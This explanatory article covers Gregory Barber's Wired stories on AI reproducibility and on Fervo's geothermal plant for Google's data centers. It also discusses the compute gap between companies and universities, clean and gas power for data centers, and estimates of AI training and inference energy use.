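# Gregory Barber's Wired reporting on AI computing, energy use and data centers

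## Who Gregory Barber is and what is known of the reporting

Gregory Barber is a San Francisco journalist who was a staff writer at Wired, the American technology magazine, from 2019 until about December 2023 and covered energy and the environment. Two Wired stories linked to Barber deal with AI computing or the electricity that runs it. A 2019 story is about whether researchers can repeat each other's AI results, and a 2023 story is about a geothermal plant in Nevada that helps power Google's data centers. The stories touch on three disputes: who can afford to do AI research, where clean electricity for data centers will come from, and whether more efficient machines can hold down total energy use. Wired's own text was not available, so this account relies on other outlets' summaries, Barber's public posts and the studies behind the stories.

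### Career

The main source for Barber's years at Wired is *Wired staff writer Barber departs*, a short notice from Talking Biz News, a site that follows journalists' job moves. According to the notice, Barber earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and English literature at Columbia University and joined Wired in 2019. He won the 2022 Walter Sullivan Award for science features for a long story about lithium mining in the Nevada desert and a fragile species of buckwheat that the mining could drive to extinction. The story involves a conflict between two environmental goals, because lithium is used in batteries for electric cars and power grids.

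The notice that Wired had laid Barber off "last week" is undated, but other notices on the same site help to date it. On December 12, 2023, *McKenna among the Wired layoffs* (Roush, 2023) reported that the health writer Maryn McKenna was among that week's layoffs, and *Space writer Skibba departing Wired* (Roush, 2023) reported that Ramin Skibba was leaving too. Barber probably lost the job in the same round of cuts, which would put the layoff in about December 2023, but no dated notice names Barber. The exact week is also uncertain, because the notice on McKenna puts the cuts in "this week" and the one on Barber puts them in "last week".

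Barber has since written mostly about mathematics for Quanta Magazine, whose author page for Barber lists stories as recent as September 2026. Barber was a finalist for the Livingston Awards in 2026 for an MIT Technology Review investigation of the Brazilian eucalyptus plantations behind Apple's claim to carbon neutrality. The New York Times Magazine published a Barber piece on baseball radio in 2024, and Barber's Bluesky profile mentions teaching at UC Berkeley.

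### Compute, data centers and terawatt-hours

*Compute* means both the processing work that an AI model needs and the hardware that does it. A researcher who is "short of compute" may lack the machines or the money to rent time on them.

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. *Training* is the computation that sets these numbers. Typically, the computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Inference* is the computation the trained model does each time someone uses it, for instance to answer a question or label a photograph.

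Training a model uses a large amount of electricity before anyone can use it, and developers may repeat the process for experiments, after failed attempts and for new versions. Inference, which means running the trained model, uses far less electricity per query, but the total grows with the number of users. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, a critique of the technology industry's environmental claims, point out that training often gets the most public attention, while inference and the services around it can dominate electricity use once a model is widely used. For example, when a search engine makes AI answers the default, a great many ordinary searches need inference that they did not need before. Developers can also use more compute in training to get a model that needs less to run. A figure for training alone, or for one query alone, therefore leaves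 out much of a model's electricity use.

A *data center* is a building that houses servers together with their storage, network equipment, power supply and cooling. Servers need cooling because they turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Data centers built for AI rely on specialized chips that do many calculations at once, but most of the world's data centers predate the AI boom, and they also run websites, company software, video and file storage. An estimate for data centers therefore covers more than AI, and stories about one can easily be mistaken for stories about the other.

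A whole industry's yearly electricity use is usually measured in *terawatt-hours* (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. A one-kilowatt electric heater uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour, so a terawatt-hour would run about 114,000 such heaters day and night for a year. The world's data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, as much as about 23 million heaters, according to a study that Axios' *Study* (2020) summarized. Power plants are rated in megawatts, or thousands of kilowatts. A megawatt is a rate, and multiplying it by the hours the plant runs gives an amount of energy.

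### The two stories and who wrote them

The earlier story is "Artificial Intelligence Confronts a 'Reproducibility' Crisis", which Wired published on September 16, 2019. A study is reproducible if other researchers can repeat it and get the same result. The story reported calls for AI researchers to disclose, among other things, how much computing power their results took. A published citation of the story lists Barber as the author and gives the date. This is good evidence, but it is second-hand, and citations sometimes contain mistakes. *Are Those Results Reproducible?*, a summary by the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, confirms the story's subject and attributes the reporting to Wired.

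The evidence is weaker that Barber wrote the later story, "A New Type of Geothermal Power Plant Just Made the Internet a Little Greener". It concerns enhanced geothermal power, which makes electricity from hot rock by opening cracks through which water can circulate. Barber posted a link to the story on November 28, 2023, so it had appeared by that day, two weeks before the dated notices of the Wired layoffs. The post describes the Nevada project and the bigger plans of Fervo, the startup behind it, in two sentences. It does not name the story's author, and no independent page turned up that does.

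There are reasons to think Barber did. Barber wrote the post rather than reposting someone else's, the story fell within Barber's beat, and Barber was probably still at the magazine. Barber also remained interested in geothermal power. In April 2024, the climate news site Heatmap ran a Barber story on why Hawaii, despite its volcanoes, gets so little electricity from underground heat.

Barber probably wrote the geothermal story shared in his feed, but this is unconfirmed. Reporters often share their colleagues' work. When Barber links to his own, he often says so. His post about the baseball piece, for example, opens with "Wrote about", but the geothermal post has no such wording. Many other entries in his feed are reposts, including one from January 2024 in which another journalist describes, in the first person, a story about a disputed nickel mine in Minnesota. A reader could mistake that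 story for Barber's.

The same doubt applies to another Wired story in the feed, "Big Batteries Are Booming. So Are Fears They'll Catch Fire". Barber linked to it as "(old) context" in January 2025, after a fire at the Moss Landing battery installation in California. The story is about grid storage batteries, and its headline and summary do not mention AI or data centers.

### Where no Barber story has turned up

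Two stories are very few for someone who spent more than four years on the staff. The search for others was incomplete, so Barber may have written more, including on topics missing from this list.

With that caution, no Wired story by Barber has turned up on where companies build data centers, their water use, the supply of AI chips, or the greenhouse gases that come from training models. These are large parts of the subject. A data center's location determines which power grid and water supply it draws on. Gujral and colleagues argue that moving computing to a region with cleaner electricity may put new pressure on that region's water, land or grid. Chips add environmental burdens through mining, manufacturing and the electronic waste created when companies replace their hardware often. Training emissions depend on how much electricity a run uses and how the local grid produces it, so the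 same run can have very different emissions in two places.

Barber's later investigation of the eucalyptus plantations examines how technology companies try to offset their carbon emissions by planting trees. But it appeared in MIT Technology Review, more than a year after the layoff, and Barber traces it to Apple's announcement of a "carbon neutral" watch, a claim about a consumer product, not AI.

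Readers might easily mistake the Wired story "Data centers aren't devouring the planet's electricity—yet" for Barber's work. It came out in 2020, while he was on the staff, and covered the study behind the 205 TWh figure. Koomey, who co-wrote the study, lists Wired among the outlets that had reported the findings in his blog post *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The reference list of Gujral and colleagues credits the Wired article to J. McMahon.

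## Whether the cost of computing keeps researchers from checking AI results

The calls for disclosure in the 2019 Wired story covered hardware, software and computing power. According to *Are Those Results Reproducible?*, such details could help other teams find cheaper ways to repeat the work. The same summary reports that as AI models need more compute, well-funded labs tend to get better results, which poorer organizations often cannot replicate.

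Some researchers think outsiders cannot test a result that took a large cluster of machines to produce. Others think missing code and data prevent more replications than a lack of hardware does, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. The evidence suggests that missing code is the bigger obstacle for ordinary experiments, while hardware is a real barrier to retraining a large model.

### The NeurIPS checklist

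NeurIPS is the leading conference in machine learning. In 2019 it required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist when they submitted a paper, and again with the final version. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe how this worked. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment. The organizers revised the wording several times. The version of April 2020, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), has 21 items in five groups:

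- For a model or algorithm, authors describe the mathematics clearly, explain their assumptions, and analyze how much time, memory and data the algorithm needs.
- For a theoretical claim, they state the claim clearly and give a complete proof.
- For a dataset, they give basic statistics such as the number of examples, say how they divided the data between training and testing, explain what they left out and how they processed the rest, and link to a copy. If they collected the data themselves, they describe how.
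- For shared code, they list the other software it depends on and supply the training code, the evaluation code and the trained model. They also include a table of results with the exact command that produces them.
- For experimental results, they report which settings they tried and how they chose among them, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the definition of the measure they used. They also give the average result and its spread, the average running time or estimated energy cost, and the computing infrastructure.

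The 2019 form probably covered less. A transcript of an earlier version, *From a slide in a NeurIPS 2018 keynote by Joelle Pineau*, includes the number of evaluation runs but does not mention training runs, running time or energy. The items that Pineau and colleagues quote from the 2019 form match the wording on that slide. So authors in 2019 may never have had to report how many times they trained a model.

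The number of training runs matters because training usually starts from random values, so running the same program twice produces slightly different models. Suppose a method scores 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A team that trains it once should expect about 80%. A team that reports only the best of ten runs should expect about 83%, and with a hundred runs it should expect 85%. A reader who sees 80% in one paper and 83% in another may wrongly conclude that the second team has a better method, when it only had ten times the computing budget. Anyone who tries to repeat the 83% with a single run has about a one in fifteen chance of reaching it.

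Pineau described a similar real case in a 2018 talk, according to the technology news site Packt Hub. Researchers made an unstated number of runs and published the top five. In the example above, the best five of twenty runs would average about 82.4%. They would also differ from each other about half as much as five ordinary runs would, so the method would look better and more consistent than it is.

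Reporting the average of many runs is more honest but takes more compute. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, complain that many AI papers still don't report how many samples their results are based on. They suggest that governments provide open computing facilities so researchers can afford larger experiments.

It is hard to tell how much the checklist achieved. In 2019, authors marked error bars, which show the spread of a result, as not applicable in 36% of submissions. About a third of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate a paper. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019, but the conference also had a new policy that expected authors to share code without requiring it. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of the research, and they do not know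 how accurate the answers were.

### When only a large cluster will do

Suppose a company reports that a new training method makes its language model better at mathematics. To test this properly, someone has to train the model with and without the method, preferably several times each. If one run needs thousands of chips for weeks, very few organizations can do it, and most of them are the company's competitors. A university without that much hardware could not repeat the test even if the company published its code.

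The best-known measurement of this gap, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), is now a few years old. It examined the quarter of 650 notable machine-learning models that used the most compute for their time. University labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81%. To avoid favoring companies, the study excluded models that counted as notable only because many people used them.

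The study also compared the hardware that authors reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021. Teams with a company researcher had machines about five times as powerful as those of other teams. The number of papers behind this figure is unclear, because a chart caption gives 2,333 and the methods section describes a random sample of 519.

These figures show who builds large models, which is only indirect evidence of who can check them. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that some university researchers prefer projects that need less compute.

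More recent figures show the same pattern. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. This count covers all notable models, so it does not directly continue the earlier series. Spending has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

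Public support is much smaller. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a national AI computing resource for researchers. Anthropic spends about that much on compute every eight hours. The comparison is rough, because the award is for setting up the center and is only part of what the government spends on academic computing. A pilot of the same resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

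In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) looked at what universities can do with the machines they have. They surveyed 50 academic researchers, recruited through social media and word of mouth. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for days at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers in the cloud.

The team then estimated how long it would take to retrain well-known models on such hardware by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion adjustable numbers, originally took 64 GPUs three days. With more efficient software, four A100 GPUs, a type common in data centers, could do the same job in 18 days. Academics could therefore do some work they assume is out of reach. But training time grows quickly with model size. The version of Pythia with 6.9 billion numbers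 would need about 170 days on the same four GPUs, and commercial models can be far larger. Even for the small version, ten runs to measure how much the results vary would take half a year.

### When the code is missing

The strongest evidence that openness matters more than hardware is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a paper by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues that appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They tried to repeat the experiments in 30 highly cited AI studies, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They allowed up to 40 hours of work per study and did not ask the original researchers for help.

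The replication team rejected eight studies at the start because it could not get the data or hardware they needed. Of the other 22, seven had public code and data, and the team fully or partly reproduced six of them (86%). The other fifteen had public data but no usable code, and the team fully or partly reproduced five (33%). Studies with incomplete or poorly documented code were still reproducible as long as people could read the code. Describing the computing infrastructure did not seem to matter, which counts against the Wired story's idea that disclosing hardware would help others replicate results.

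The numbers are small, though, so one more failure among the seven open studies would have lowered the rate from 86% to 71%. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful in general, which would explain part of their better results.

The study is also less informative about hardware than it first appears. Some of the eight rejected studies may have been the ones where hardware mattered most. One is a 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues, almost certainly the paper on AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that needed an enormous amount of compute. Gundersen and colleagues also gave up on some replications because the hardware demands were too high, but recorded them as having used the full 40 hours, so a few failures that seem to be due to a lack of time may have been caused by inadequate hardware.

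A 2019 study by Edward Raff also supports the case for openness. Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded for 63.5%. According to Pineau and colleagues, his success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the difference probably overstates how much their help mattered. Still, an author's advice does not provide more computing power, so many failures probably came from missing information.

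Pineau and colleagues also answer the objection that some experiments are too large to repeat. They point out that others reproduced AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. For Go, they cite ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. But ELF OpenGo came from Facebook's AI lab, so it mainly shows that one rich company can reproduce another's results.

Companies also share less code than academics, so when an outsider cannot reproduce a company's model, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is a lack of machines, a lack of code, or both. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. They estimated that a paper written only by academics had about an 81% chance of coming with code, compared with about 49% for one written only by company researchers. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024),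 a report from a National Science Foundation workshop, says that many large-scale results are hard or impossible to reproduce because academics need the data, infrastructure and software together.

### Cheaper AI and the newest models

Falling prices are the other reason to think hardware will matter less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. This cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 40 cents per thousand.

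How fast the cost of a correct answer falls depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. But costs are clearly falling, which lets researchers who study how models behave ask more questions and repeat each one many times. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the leading models.

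This does not make the newest models easy to check, for two reasons. First, the 13-fold figure is for reaching a fixed score, and the best models keep moving past it. By the time a capability is cheap, the claims people most want to check are about a newer, more expensive model. Second, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the performance gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. Some evidence suggests that academic testing lags too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 12,202 papers that evaluated AI models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. Cost may be one reason, but researchers may also choose older models out of habit or because they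 are easier to compare with earlier work.

The other reason is that Roodman and Bye measured the price of inference, not of training. A researcher with $300 can check whether a model really gets 75% on a science test, but finding out whether a new training method caused that score means training the model again, which requires the code, the data and a great deal of compute. Gundersen and colleagues warn that when a company keeps its code and training data private, outsiders may find its results almost impossible to reproduce.

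### Evidence that would help decide

A better replication study would use recent papers, include the very large experiments, and record what first stopped each attempt. To test the two explanations directly, researchers could also take results that nobody has reproduced and randomly give some replication teams the original code and data, some a large computing budget, and some both. If code and data alone raised the success rate almost as much as having both, the case for openness would be much stronger. If teams with the code and data still failed until they got the computing budget, hardware would be the main problem.

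The answer would probably depend on the size of the experiment, so the study should report small and large experiments separately. The Pythia estimates suggest that hardware can be the limit even when the developers have published enough detail for others to copy the training. There is no comparable evidence for the largest commercial models because their developers have not released what an outside team would need to try copying theirs.

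## Whether new clean power can supply data centers

The November 2023 Wired story is about Project Red, a small geothermal plant in northern Nevada that the startup Fervo developed with Google's backing. In his post about the story, Barber calls the project "first-of-its-kind" and "a preamble to bigger plans". Three years later, Fervo has a commercial power station in Utah and a large new contract with Google. But the gas power that developers have proposed for data centers far exceeds all the geothermal power Fervo has agreed to sell.

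### How the Nevada plant works

A conventional geothermal plant needs hot rock, underground water and natural cracks for the water to flow through, all in the same place. Hot rock exists almost everywhere at some depth, but the combination is rare. Enhanced geothermal plants make the cracks and supply the water.

At Project Red, Fervo drilled two wells about 7,700 feet deep, then continued sideways through rock as hot as 376°F (191°C), according to Popular Science's *Geothermal energy now helps power Google's desert data centers*. It cracked the rock between the wells by pumping in water at high pressure, a method borrowed from the oil and gas industry. Pumps push cool water down one well, and the water heats up as it moves through the cracks to the other well. The hot water then rises and goes to Blue Mountain, an older geothermal plant, which uses the heat to drive a turbine. Fiber-optic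 cables in the wells show the flow and temperature in real time, according to Google's *A first-of-its-kind geothermal project is now operational*.

In a 30-day test in 2023, the wells produced 63 liters of hot water a second, enough to generate 3.5 megawatts of electricity, S&P Global reported. If the water cools by about 100°C at the surface, it gives up roughly 26 megawatts of heat, and only about 13% of that becomes electricity. The share is low because turbines get less work out of heat at lower temperatures, and 191°C is cool for a power plant.

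Popular Science described the 3.5 megawatts as "sustained" power. In *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, the energy analyst Barnard (2026) explains that the figure was a peak and admits making the same mistake. Fervo has since estimated that the plant averaged 2.1 megawatts over more than 614 days of production. Equipment at the wells used about a third of that, leaving 1.4 megawatts. These numbers come from a model because no meter records Project Red's electricity separately.

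Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, had about 770,000 AI chips and a computing demand of nearly a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in July 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). Supplying that much power would take about 285 Project Reds at their test peak, or about 700 at their average net output. The comparison is a poor guide to the technology's limits, because Fervo kept the Nevada wells short and close together to learn quickly, even though this reduced their output.

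### Why data centers want firm power

Firm power is electricity available at any hour, whatever the weather. It suits data centers because they run day and night. Training a leading AI model can run continuously for months, with the machines drawing 70–80% of their maximum power on average, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). Demand can jump within milliseconds, but it is almost flat from hour to hour.

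A data center that relies only on solar panels needs enough batteries and spare panels to get through the longest cloudy spell of the year. Newkirk and colleagues compared two sites with nearly the same yearly sunshine, one in Colorado and one in a foggy part of northern California. They calculated that off-grid solar power would cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site, because the worst five days at the California site are much darker. Geothermal plants can keep generating power through cloudy weather.

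Geothermal plants do break down. Nevada's well records show that Fervo's Project Red produced no water from December 2024 to April 2025. Fervo reports that the plant was available 98.4% of the time, but that figure excludes long outages that the company attributes to surface equipment and the grid. Excluding them may be a fair way to judge the wells, but a customer still loses power during those outages.

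The wells may also be cooling. The water came up at 173°C in November 2025 and 167°C in May 2026. Its temperature fell to 117°C in June and recovered to 158°C in July. Barnard warns that Fervo was changing how it ran the experiment, which makes these readings hard to interpret. A commercial plant has to last about 30 years, and nobody has run one of these reservoirs for nearly that long.

### What it means to "power" a data center

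Project Red's electricity goes through Blue Mountain to the utility NV Energy, as Gallucci reported for the news site Canary Media. The plant has no private line to Google. On a shared grid, nobody can trace electricity from one plant to one customer. When a company says a plant powers its data centers, it usually means it has a contract to pay for the plant's output and counts that output against its own use. In its announcement, Google carefully describes the power as flowing to the local grid that serves its Nevada data centers.

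The value of a company's claim to run on clean energy depends partly on how it counts that energy. Suppose a data center uses a steady 100 megawatts, and its owner buys all the power from a solar farm that produces 400 megawatts for six hours a day and nothing the rest of the time. Over a year, the farm produces as much energy as the data center uses, so with *yearly matching* the owner can say that the data center runs on 100% clean energy. With *hourly matching*, only 25% of its use counts as clean, because other plants, often gas-fired ones, supply its power for the other 18 hours a day. If the owner instead bought power from a geothermal plant with a steady output of 100 megawatts, the figure would be 100% under both methods.

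In 2020 Google set the stricter goal of running on carbon-free energy every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. That made firm sources such as geothermal much more valuable to the company. But according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), Google now calls its 2030 clean-energy goals a "moonshot".

Even hourly matching doesn't show that a purchase added clean power to the grid. A company could match every hour by buying power from a dam built in 1960, and the dam's other customers would have to get their electricity elsewhere. For the climate, it matters more whether the purchase led to a plant that would not otherwise have been built.

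### The evidence that purchases create new plants

Google's purchase of power from Project Red is a good example of a deal that probably helped get new clean power built. Google signed its agreement with Fervo in 2021, two years before the plant produced power, when few other buyers would have taken the risk. Scientific American's *Google Taps Hot Rocks to Cool Climate* quotes a description of Google as "truly catalytic" for the project.

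In June 2024, Fervo agreed with Google and NV Energy to supply 115 megawatts in Nevada, according to the petroleum-engineering magazine JPT. Google has since contracted for another 396 megawatts, more than 100 times the pilot's peak output in testing, with deliveries due to start in 2028. Google and Fervo also have a framework for developing up to 3 gigawatts, but Google has not ordered that power.

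Fervo Energy's Utah plant, Cape Station, began sending power to the grid on September 24, 2026, and its first unit started commercial operation six days later. Fervo says the unit produced 33 megawatts beyond what the plant itself used. The company expects two more units of the same size by January 1, 2027, and another 400 megawatts in 2028. If Fervo succeeds, Cape Station will produce about half the power that Colossus 2 needed for computing in July 2026.

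It is too early to judge how well the Utah plant works. It ran for only the last week of September and delivered 726 megawatt-hours that month, about 22 hours' worth at full output. Cost is a bigger uncertainty. Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* calls the plant a milestone but says the industry still has to tackle high costs. Patel (2026), in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone*, also points to technical and operational problems that developers must solve before building on a large scale.

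Google's influence is also harder to measure now than it was in 2021. Fervo has binding contracts and related arrangements for 1,054 megawatts, and Google's contract covers 396 of them, or about 38%. Other customers want this power too, so they might have paid for some of the same plants without Google. And if a new plant only supplies a new data center, it keeps emissions from rising but doesn't reduce them.

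### The gas plants planned for data centers

By August 2026, US developers were planning 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity mainly to supply data centers, nearly twice as much as in January. The figure comes from the research group Global Energy Monitor and appears in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026). By comparison, Google's 2023 announcement cites a US Department of Energy estimate that geothermal could provide up to 120 gigawatts nationwide by 2050.

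Many of the gas plants may never be built. Only 16.9 gigawatts, or 9%, was under construction. More than half of the data-center projects had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no start year. Martos says it is almost impossible to guess which proposals are realistic. S&P Global reports that announcements of new power projects may be slowing as developers turn to permits, contracts and financing for the ones they already have. Still, the gas capacity under construction for data centers is 16 times all the capacity Fervo has under contract.

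SB Energy is developing a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, with OpenAI as a tenant. According to Latitude Media (2026), it will have 10 gigawatts of new power capacity, 9.2 of them from gas. Colossus 2 already draws power from its own gas plant across the state line in Mississippi. Satellite measurements show that the plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung damage, have been far higher than its permit would suggest.

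Estimates of how much the planned plants would warm the climate differ widely:

- A Bloomberg News analysis, quoted in Nelder (2026), in *Data Center Emissions*, covers 99 proposed plants with 126 gigawatts of capacity. At normal running rates they would emit 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, about a fifth of what the whole US power industry emits now. If they ran flat out, it would be up to a third.
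- The Environmental Integrity Project's *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers* covers 143 gigawatts and arrives at 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.
- Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, project that AI data centers worldwide will emit 68.7 million metric tons in 2030 under current policies, up from 20.4 million in 2024.

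The 662 million tons looks like an upper limit. If every plant ran at full power all year, it would work out to about 0.53 tons per megawatt-hour, a plausible rate for a mix of gas plants, but real plants stop for maintenance and often run below capacity. Xie and colleagues' projection is much lower, partly because it ends in 2030 and is based on data centers' expansion plans and the grids that serve them rather than on a list of proposed gas plants. If grids become clean fast enough to reach net zero by 2050, their 2030 figure falls to 48.3 million tons, but they warn that fossil-fuel generators at the data centers would cancel part of that reduction.

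None of these figures includes the effects of what people use AI for. In *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* (2026), Alpine and colleagues used a model of the world economy to estimate how emissions would change if AI made both fossil-fuel and renewable energy production more efficient. In the model, emissions rise by a net 0.47 to 1.8 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2–4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The main reason is that AI helps companies find and extract more oil and gas. Two of the four researchers run a campaign on this issue, and the wide range shows that the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the estimate is even roughly right, clean electricity for data centers would address only part of AI's effect on the climate.

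### Whether clean power can arrive in time

Gas is no longer an especially quick source of power, though companies often choose it for speed. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines and more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. They assume a developer can build an off-grid solar and battery system in two years and a gas plant in about four.

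The study then estimates the cost of the delay. An AI chip rents for about $2.40 an hour, so 100,000 chips that sit idle for a year forgo about $2.1 billion. Electricity for the same chips would cost very roughly $250 million a year, even at the 27 cents per kilowatt-hour that the study calculates for solar and batteries in West Texas. Starting two years sooner can therefore be worth far more than cheap electricity. Off-grid solar is rarely the cheapest option before the cost of delay is included. Once it is, solar is cheapest in 85% of US locations, or about 55% if developers can build gas plants in three years.

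This challenges the idea that fast growth requires gas. Yet developers keep proposing gas plants, for a few possible reasons. The study doesn't consider reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a car engine and are much faster to get than large turbines. Global Energy Monitor counts 45 gigawatts of them in projects for data centers, nearly a quarter of the total. The solar systems in the study also fall short of full power for up to 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, which some operators may not accept. And the study may overestimate the cost of waiting for power, since a company that knows its power will be late can delay buying chips.

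Geothermal probably can't fill much of the gap this decade. Newkirk and colleagues did not model it, but they cite earlier research concluding that its supply chains are unlikely to mature in time for near-term AI demand. Fervo's progress is some evidence against this. The company built the power facility for its first Utah unit in 23 months, about as long as Newkirk and colleagues allow for solar, and hopes to cut that to 18. But that unit produces 33 megawatts, and Fervo has yet to deliver most of its contracted power. For the next few years, solar with batteries is the more realistic clean alternative to gas.

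### Apple's eucalyptus trees

Companies can also keep emitting carbon and pay to have it removed from the air elsewhere. Barber wrote about this after leaving Wired, in the April 2025 feature for MIT Technology Review. Apple is relying on millions of eucalyptus trees in Brazil to help meet its climate goal, and according to the feature's summary, some ecologists and local residents doubt the plan. Barber wrote that eucalyptus became "the tool of choice" for companies that want to remove a lot of carbon fast.

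A German court later ruled that Apple could no longer market its watch as "CO2 neutral", according to a post Barber shared in September 2025. The ruling concerns watch advertising, so it does not settle what a company may say about the electricity its data centers use.

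## Whether efficiency can contain the energy and water use of AI

No Barber story on this question has turned up, but researchers were debating it during Barber's years at Wired, and the magazine covered the debate in the 2020 story credited to J. McMahon. Some argued that computers were becoming efficient fast enough to hold down their total electricity use, while others expected people to use more computing as it got cheaper. Efficiency did keep the total almost flat in the 2010s. Since then, electricity use has grown quickly even though AI has kept getting more efficient. Water use is much harder to estimate.

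### The 626,000-pound estimate

In 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that one AI training procedure had emitted 626,000 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Many people later quoted this figure as the emissions from training a single model.

The procedure was really a *neural architecture search*, in which a computer tries many model designs to find a good one. Google researchers had used it to find a language model called the Evolved Transformer. Such a search can involve thousands of training runs, but developers do it only once, and others can then reuse the design. This made it a poor guide to ordinary training.

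The estimate was also far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less. They explain the difference by two mistakes:

- Strubell's team assumed older chips and an average American data center. Google had used chips designed for AI, in an efficient data center with cleaner electricity. This made the estimate about five times too high.
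- The team assumed that the search had trained full-size models. Google had tested the designs on a smaller task and scaled up only the best ones. This made the estimate another 18.7 times too high.

Training a medium-sized version of the finished model took 120 chip-hours, cost about $40 and emitted less than 2.4 kilograms. Anyone who gave 284 tons as the emissions from training it therefore overstated them by a factor of about 120,000.

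Eight of the ten people who wrote the correction worked at Google, which had an interest in a lower number. But they had company records that Strubell's team lacked, and Strubell made suggestions on an earlier version of their work.

Even so, ordinary training soon reached emissions on the scale of the mistaken estimate. Patterson and colleagues calculate a run's energy use by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the power each one draws, then adding the data center's overhead for cooling and other equipment. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 405 chip-years, or about 3.5 million chip-hours. At roughly 360 watts per chip, including overhead, the run used 1,287 megawatt-hours. Generating that electricity produced about 0.43 tons of emissions per megawatt-hour, for a total of 552 tons, nearly twice the 2019 figure.

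These numbers are out of date because developers now train on much larger clusters. A hypothetical cluster that drew 100 megawatts for 90 days would use 216,000 megawatt-hours, about 170 times as much as training GPT-3 did.

More recently, companies have published figures for inference. Adolf (2026) reports in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that Google puts its median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34. Training GPT-3 used as much electricity as about 5.4 billion of those Gemini prompts, which users would send in less than a week at a billion prompts a day.

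### Why electricity use stayed nearly flat in the 2010s

The best evidence that efficiency can contain energy use is *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, by Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), the source of the 205 TWh figure for 2018. The researchers made a *bottom-up estimate*, in which they multiplied counts of equipment by the power each item uses, then added cooling and other overhead. They concluded that the world's data centers increased their computing by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while using only 6% more electricity. Patterson and colleagues note that the increase in electricity use predicted in 2010 was 70%.

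Computing grew 550% from 2010 to 2018, to 6.5 times its 2010 level, while electricity use grew 6%. Each unit of computing therefore took about 84% less electricity in 2018 than in 2010, a fall of about 20% a year. Without that fall, the same computing would have used about 1,260 TWh in 2018.

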